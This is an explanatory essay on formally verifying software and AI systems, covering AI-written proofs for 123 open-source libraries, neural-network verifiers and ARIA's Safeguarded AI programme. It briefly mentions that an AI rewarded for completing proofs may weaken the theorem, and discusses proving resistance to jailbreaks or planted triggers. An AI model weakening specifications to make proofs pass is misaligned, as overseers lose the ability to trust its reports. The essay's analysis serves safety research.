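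AI can write very long formal proofs in mathematics once everybody agrees on the theorem. Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the eventual success partly to a shared map of the dependencies between statements, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced a proof, roughly 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in it.

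The proof's 17 million lines are too many for anyone to read, but reading them is unnecessary because the statement they prove is short and mathematicians have known for more than a century what it should say. Hardly any software has such a short, long-established statement of what should be proved about it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem applied AI-written proofs to software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone.

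The libraries already had fuzz tests, which each feed data into a library at a particular entry point. Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).

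RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and that a typical proof was about 600,000 lines long. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, then corrected the code and proved the corrected version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which few fuzz tests would try. Others included a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a mistake that let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

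To rely on these theorems, people have to trust Rocq, the theorem statements, and the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. They don't have to trust a compiler, because the proofs are about compiled code. But that code is for RISC-V processors, and most laptops, phones and servers use other kinds. Compiling the same library for one of those produces different machine code, which no theorem covers, so people who run it have to trust the compiler.

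Anthropic says that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The work covers only programs that run one thread at a time and contain all their library code in a single file. The property "exits normally" is also narrow, since an image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it. Each theorem covers a library only as its fuzz test uses it, but an application may call the same functions in a different order.

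The people who wrote the study work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, or at Theorem, which sells verification tools to software teams, as VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* explains. Press reports from that week relay Anthropic's account, and no outside group seems to have published a check of the work. An outsider could test the proofs by running Rocq again, but the proofs are probably the most reliable part. Reading the 239 theorem statements and the model of Linux, then looking for crashes that the theorems should exclude, would be more useful.

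### Writing the right theorem

The fuzz tests gave Claude a ready-made statement of what to prove, which most software lacks. Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much this matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which the code breaks a rule it should obey. The researchers supplied the rule in some trials and left the model to work it out in others.

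| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (running code on unknowns instead of numbers) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

The model found every bug by attempting a proof when it was given the rule to prove, and fewer than half when it was not. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a rule that the researchers know to be broken also hints at where to look. In a separate round of testing, the researchers found an undisclosed bug in the Linux eBPF verifier, which shows that tools for checking programs need checking too.

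AI can also write specifications, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example from a study of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave one system a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the Lean version of the false claim had a valid proof.

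In another study they cite, an agent wrote graduate-level statements that Lean accepted as well formed 89.5% of the time, but the statements had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. A third team asked AI models to describe real distributed systems in a formal language. The descriptions scored close to 100% for grammar and about 46% for matching the code. Asked to describe etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers, Claude produced a textbook version of the underlying algorithm that had little to do with etcd. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

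Engineers at Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the part people have to trust was harder to write than the proofs. The effort exposed a technical error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The Ethereum Foundation's published list of what people still have to trust in a similar project includes the official description of the processor, the tools that convert it into Lean, and the theorem statements. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

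Security experts rank formal verification as important but not as the first priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, behind permission systems for AI agents and research on generating secure code, and was not among the six priorities they judged most cost-effective. The item they ranked covered only provable mechanisms to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI or a thief copying data out of a secure system.

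This ranking reflects opinions collected before the study of 123 libraries, and cheaper proofs might have changed the judgement about cost. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict, and reviewers with no financial interest examined the paper with it in mind.

### What neural-network verifiers prove

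Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof about other programs, but nobody has a comparable proof about Claude. Researchers do prove things about neural networks, mostly that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Suppose a network looks at a photograph and gives a score to each possible label. The verifier tries to prove that

score for "stop sign" > score for every other label

for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. This property is called local robustness. It matters because attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people see no difference.

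There are far too many altered images to test each one, so verifiers calculate with ranges of values instead. Take a tiny network that receives a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Many networks consist largely of units like these two, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that y is at most 2.

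The calculation did not account for the two units never being positive at the same time. The verifier uses this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y is at most 1 in both cases, the proof succeeds.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Sixty such units can give 2⁶⁰ cases, and checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 36 years. Large networks have millions of units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Good verifiers do much better than the worst case by finding tighter ranges, so they need to split on few units.

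Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The properties they checked were closer to real safety rules than local robustness is. One was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers could write this rule down because the inputs were already distances, angles and speeds. They could not write it the same way for a network that receives a photograph, because no input directly represents the other aircraft's position.

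Teams that build verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP, which a tool called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The largest network in the competition's recent benchmarks is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and each proof about it covers images close to a single photograph. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because their parts multiply each other's outputs. The transformers in the competition had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

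These proofs also describe a mathematical model that can differ from what the computer runs. Many verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find wrongly classified images in neighbourhoods that a verifier had declared safe.

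One kind of proof already works for a very large language model, so size is not the only obstacle. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally.

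FlashProve partly answers Dickson's complaint that chatbot users can't tell which program wrote the text they see. A regulator could test a model and then confirm that the company is serving the same one to customers. The developers proved in Lean that their reference verifier accepts only valid claims, though they warn that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code may not match exactly. But FlashProve establishes only that the model did its arithmetic correctly for one input, so the proof would be equally valid if the reply contained instructions for making a weapon.

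### Shorter proofs from understanding

A verifier that treats a network as a mass of numbers must check a huge number of cases. Somebody who understood how the network works might need to check far fewer, just as Hoare's proof covered every pair of numbers in only twelve lines. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

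Researchers trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A computer can try them all, which proves exactly how accurate the network is. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, far too many to try.

Gross and colleagues studied the networks and found that, roughly, each one gives the most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof that the network gets an input right only has to show that the largest number affects the output more than the others combined, and one calculation can show this for many inputs at once. The researchers wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tried them on 151 trained networks. A proof whose length grew with 64³ instead of 64⁴ guaranteed an accuracy of about 95%, while the true accuracy was above 99%. Even shorter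 proofs gave weaker guarantees. Proofs based on a better explanation of the network gave guarantees closer to its true accuracy.

Their main difficulty was small errors with no pattern. Suppose a network's output includes 1,000 contributions that nobody can explain, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they vary at random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to no more than about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which could bring the total to 10. Unless somebody can explain why they cancel, the guarantee becomes useless as the network grows, even though the network works well.

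This is a serious problem for the hope that interpretability will let us prove properties of large networks. Researchers can explain part of what a language model does and check by experiment that the explanation is roughly right. A proof must also limit the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, which in a large model is most of what the model does. Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem, and both co-wrote the study of 123 libraries. Their proofs about ordinary code now run to millions of lines, but the networks in their earlier proofs had only one layer.

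### How far this is from "does no harm"

Local robustness doesn't ensure that a network is right, because a network that labels every photograph "stop sign" is perfectly robust. For language, robustness is not always desirable, because adding the word "not" to a question should often change the answer. Marco Casadio and colleagues, in *NLP Verification* (2024), verified small networks that recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?". They turned each sentence into a list of numbers and proved that the network's answer stays the same for every list in a region around it. But most lists in such a region don't correspond to any sentence, and a rephrased question may fall outside the region.

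A proof that an AI does no harm would have to cover every input, not only those close to a known example. It would also have to cover long series of actions, because an agent can do damage through steps that each look harmless. And it would need a world model and a specification that connect the network's outputs to harm to people. Existing verifiers address the first requirement for small networks, but not the other two.

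If engineers can define exactly which outputs are dangerous, an ordinary program can often block them without any proof about the network. When engineers can't write that definition, they need the network's judgement, but they also can't write the theorem they would have to prove. This is why the engineers behind HACMS applied their proofs to the isolation between programs, and it is a good reason to expect the same approach to work for AI sooner than proofs about the network itself.

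Some useful properties avoid the trade-off because people can state them without defining harm. For example, a language model's developers could publish 1,000 dangerous requests and try to prove that the model refuses each one, whatever phrase of up to 20 tokens comes before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ such phrases, far too many to test. A proof would rule out every jailbreak or hidden trigger in such a phrase for those requests, including any planted by the model's own trainers.

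Proving this for a model with billions of parameters would show that the gap is narrowing, provided that the model still answered harmless questions about as well as before and that outsiders with the weights failed to find a counterexample. Researchers could measure progress earlier by proving the same property for models with a million, ten million and a hundred million parameters, and recording how the length of the proof grows and how many requests it covers. If the proofs grew roughly in step with the models, extending them to larger models would mainly require more money. If the share of requests they could cover fell towards zero as the models grew, developers would have more reason to focus on verifying the software around the model.

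## Whether guarantees can arrive in time and be adopted

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, has already shifted its Safeguarded AI programme towards verifying software. The programme began in 2024 with a plan to guarantee how AI behaves when it runs systems such as power grids and supply chains, but by 2026 its main aim was to protect computers from attack. ARIA's reasons for the change matter beyond Britain, because a guarantee protects nobody if it arrives after the dangerous systems do or if nobody uses it.

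### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, designed ARIA's £59 million programme and was its first director. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed ending the programme with a working gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The AI had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA compared the guarantees to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

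Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each one an objection to refute.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications | Expanded it |
| Machine learning | An AI trained to meet such a specification would not be competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, with a proven limit on risk and better results than uncertified rivals | Cancelled it |
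| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organisation that runs one in everyday production | Redirected it to cybersecurity |

Nine teams received money for early work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

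ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for its machine-learning area. ARIA wanted strict security and governance for this work because the same skills could help people misuse AI, and it warned that it might fund nobody. It expected a full description of the modelling language by September 2026, the software built on it a year later, and finished products or pilots by the end of 2027.

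### Why the plan needed speed

Dalrymple hoped that rival developers and governments would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought such an agreement could hold if it had to last less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Two countries each expect unconstrained AI to bring 100 units of benefit a year for 50 years. If either or both use it now, there is a 20% chance of an immediate catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country that uses it therefore expects 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 units. Suppose instead that both spend ten years using only guaranteed systems, worth 5 units a year, and then enjoy the full benefit safely. Each gets

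10 × 5 + 40 × 100 = 4,050

so neither gains by breaking the agreement. If the wait is 15 years, the total falls to 3,575 and both would rather break it. To make a 15-year wait worthwhile, guaranteed systems would have to deliver more than a third of the value of unconstrained AI.

Whether a country waits also depends on whether it trusts its rival to wait. A country that waits ten years while its rival goes ahead expects only 0.8 × 4,050 = 3,240 units, so a country that expects its rival to go ahead will go ahead too.

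### The change of course

ARIA invited bids for the £18 million by 1 October 2025. On 28 November it announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning area. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the bidders. The last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

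Dalrymple came to favour a formally verified firewall for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires but now often send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI* (Milmo, January 2026) quoted Dalrymple as saying that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of the most advanced AI.

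Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, was its director by May, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, gives two reasons for the change in direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

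ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, mentions another assumption that failed. ARIA had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use it. Developers released such AI to the public anyway, and a gatekeeper offers much less protection when people can get the same abilities through an ordinary chat window.

ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, offered £20 million for verified security software. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for independent attackers to try to break it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The attackers can watch the work throughout. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

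ARIA has since chosen eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its overview includes no results from the attacks. The work is due to end in November 2027, so a team that began on the planned start date of 1 September 2026 would have time for at most eight cycles, with a total of eight weeks of concentrated attack.

### What the change shows

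ARIA never paid anyone to build the competitive, certified controller that was meant to refute the second objection, so the programme produced no evidence either way on whether one is possible. The cancellation is better evidence about timing. Less than two years after Dalrymple published his plan, one of its strongest supporters no longer thought the central part was worth paying for separately, and its next director doubted that the agreement it was meant to support would come in time.

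ARIA's promise for the near future is now much narrower. A firewall handles only streams of bits, so engineers can describe everything that could reach it without modelling a city or defining harm. ARIA acknowledges that this excludes attacks that trick staff or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels (such as measuring a chip's power use). It cites estimates that attacks through software alone cause 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. If verified software stopped every one of those attacks, the benefit would be enormous, but 60% to 70% of the losses would remain.

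Claude's work on 123 libraries suggests that ARIA has good reason to expect AI to supply the missing skills for writing proofs. But the £18 million for the cancelled area was also meant to pay for AI that builds accurate models of physical systems, reasons coherently about uncertainty and trains controllers that a verifier can check. It is less clear that these abilities will come from general AI progress. AI companies can train an AI to write proofs because a checker marks each attempt automatically, but no program can confirm that a model of a hospital's supply chain matches the real one.

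Progress in AI also means people will need the guarantees sooner. Whether it helps overall depends on which step is slowest. Faster AI may help deliver the guarantees in time if that step is writing proofs, but better proof-writing will hardly help if it is getting engineers, regulators and the public to agree on a specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, which matters because a proof checker can't make an uncooperative AI produce good proofs.

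### Competing with unverified AI

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he denies that it can replace work on making general AI safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He thinks people should use verified software where it is better, but some tasks will still need machine learning, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those. He also thinks that an agreement to build only tools, not agents, would not last, because once a capable tool exists, somebody will ask it which action is best, send the answer to a robot and keep repeating the process.

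Dalrymple and colleagues replied to worries about cost in their 2024 paper. They argued that specifications, world models and verification tools are expensive to create, but that developers can spread the cost over many systems.

These arguments concern different costs, which a simple formula separates:

cost of a guarantee per system = F/n + v + L

Here F is the one-off cost of the model, the specification and the tools, n is the number of systems that share them, v is the cost of verifying each system, and L is the value lost because the verified system performs worse. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that F/n shrinks as n grows. Hatfield-Dodds worries about L, which does not change with n.

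Suppose a manufacturer spends £50 million on a model and specification for warehouse robots, then £200,000 to verify each warehouse's system instead of £1 million to test it thoroughly. Verification saves £800,000 per warehouse, so if the verified robots work just as well, the manufacturer recovers its £50 million by the 63rd warehouse. But if the robots keep stopping for people who were never in danger, and each warehouse loses £1 million of business as a result, that loss exceeds the saving. Selling more systems then adds to the total loss, unless customers, insurers or the law put a high enough value on the extra safety.

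The argument about shared costs also holds only if the systems are alike. Millions of computers can run the same verified firewall, and its specification hardly depends on who owns them. But a hospital and a port each need their own world model, and much of F recurs for each one.

L can even be negative. If an operator refuses to let unverified AI control a power station, a verified controller has to compete only with the existing methods, and may well beat them. Dalrymple looked for fields like this, where distrust was already keeping automation out, and which scientists understand well and can measure. This is a sensible way to choose a first demonstration, but we could infer little from a success there about general assistants, which millions of people already use without any guarantee.

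ARIA's shift to cybersecurity makes it easier for verified systems to compete with unverified ones. Its example projects include a verified control system for WireGuard, a widely used method of making private connections over the internet. The system would control which devices can find and reach each other, without changing the encrypted connection. Users would probably notice no loss of performance. But this avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection instead of answering it, because software that controls network access can't substitute for general AI.

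### Safety cases and audits

Developers and governments have also looked for assurance that doesn't depend on proof. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI asked for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Illinois's SB 315 calls for independent audits. Both methods can start with today's AI systems because neither requires a world model or a definition of harm that a machine can check.

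Suppose a company wants an AI agent to install software updates in a hospital. Its safety case might include a proof that the agent can reach patient records only through one guarded channel, along with test results, a report from hired attackers, and a plan for switching the agent off. An auditor would check that the tests took place and that the hospital is running the version the company described. This would help close the gap Dickson pointed out between a proven design and the machine in use.

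A safety case can be persuasive and still wrong. Readers have to judge how well a month of tests predicts the next five years, and a company has a strong incentive to present its evidence favourably. An auditor may lack the access or expertise to notice if the evidence has been slanted. A formal proof is much harder to present misleadingly, though readers still have to judge its assumptions in the same way.

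In practice the methods are converging. ARIA will judge its security teams by the overall strength of what it calls the assurance case. It will look at whether the specification is complete and the threat model realistic, what users still have to trust, and how well the software survives attack. This is very close to a safety case that includes a proof. For most AI systems, such a safety case seems a more realistic route to adoption than requiring a guarantee for every dangerous system, because the proven part can start small and grow as the tools improve.

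### Where the money goes

If people overvalue certainty, a promise of guaranteed safety could draw money away from measures that would reduce risk more. British public spending shows little sign of this so far.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for about three and a half years, or roughly £17 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's increase alone is about twice Safeguarded AI's budget. ARIA's *Funding* also lists Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal with each other securely, part of which aims at provable guarantees. Even if all of Scaling Trust counted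 as spending on proof, the two programmes would total about £109 million, less than the institute's increase.

Some of the same funders also support partial measures. The institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI act as people intend. It has more than £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by DSIT, the government's science and technology department. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA among the project's supporters.

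These totals can't show what would have happened without the promise of guarantees. ARIA exists to fund long shots, so it might have spent the £59 million on another long shot rather than on testing AI. The totals also leave out private money and the time of skilled people, who may be scarcer than money. An expert in formal verification who joins a safety team might otherwise have spent the year looking for flaws in a new model, or might have designed chips, in which case other safety work loses nothing.

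Diverted attention is harder to measure than diverted money, and it may be the greater danger. A minister who believes that provably safe AI is five years away might see less need for audits now. A regulator might also ask for fewer tests once a developer produces a proof, which would be reasonable for the faults that the proof covers but a mistake for others. Researchers could test for this by giving regulators the same file on an AI system, adding a proof of one narrow property to half the copies, and comparing how much testing the two groups request on matters that the proof doesn't cover.

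### Adoption that would settle the dispute

ARIA calls adoption the programme's ultimate test of success, and it can require teams to open up their software if they have taken no steps towards deploying or selling it within a year of finishing. But if a water company installs a verified firewall because a grant pays for it, that is weak evidence of success. A better test would offer the firewall to many water companies at full price and randomly choose which buyers get it first, since the companies keenest to buy may already be the most careful. Investigators would publish in advance the attacks that the proof should rule out, then record every break-in for two years, including those that began with a phone call to an employee.

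Supporters would have a strong case if the listed kinds of attack almost disappeared, total losses fell, and the companies still ran the verified version after several major updates. Critics would have a strong case if attackers switched to other routes, or if companies went back to ordinary firewalls because each update had to wait for a new proof.

Success with firewalls would not settle the argument about gatekeepers. To test that argument, somebody has to build the controller that ARIA never commissioned and offer it to electricity grid operators alongside the best unverified AI. The operators would have to be free to choose, and would see the proven limit on risk and its assumptions. If most of them chose the verified controller and its failures stayed within the limit, Hatfield-Dodds would be wrong about competition, at least for grids. He would be right if they kept choosing the unverified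 AI, even if every proof was valid.

Dalrymple's original hope is the hardest to fulfill because it requires a developer to give something up. It would be fulfilled if a company or government held back a more profitable unverified system because its rivals had agreed to do the same and each could check the others' certificates and confirm that they described the machines actually running.
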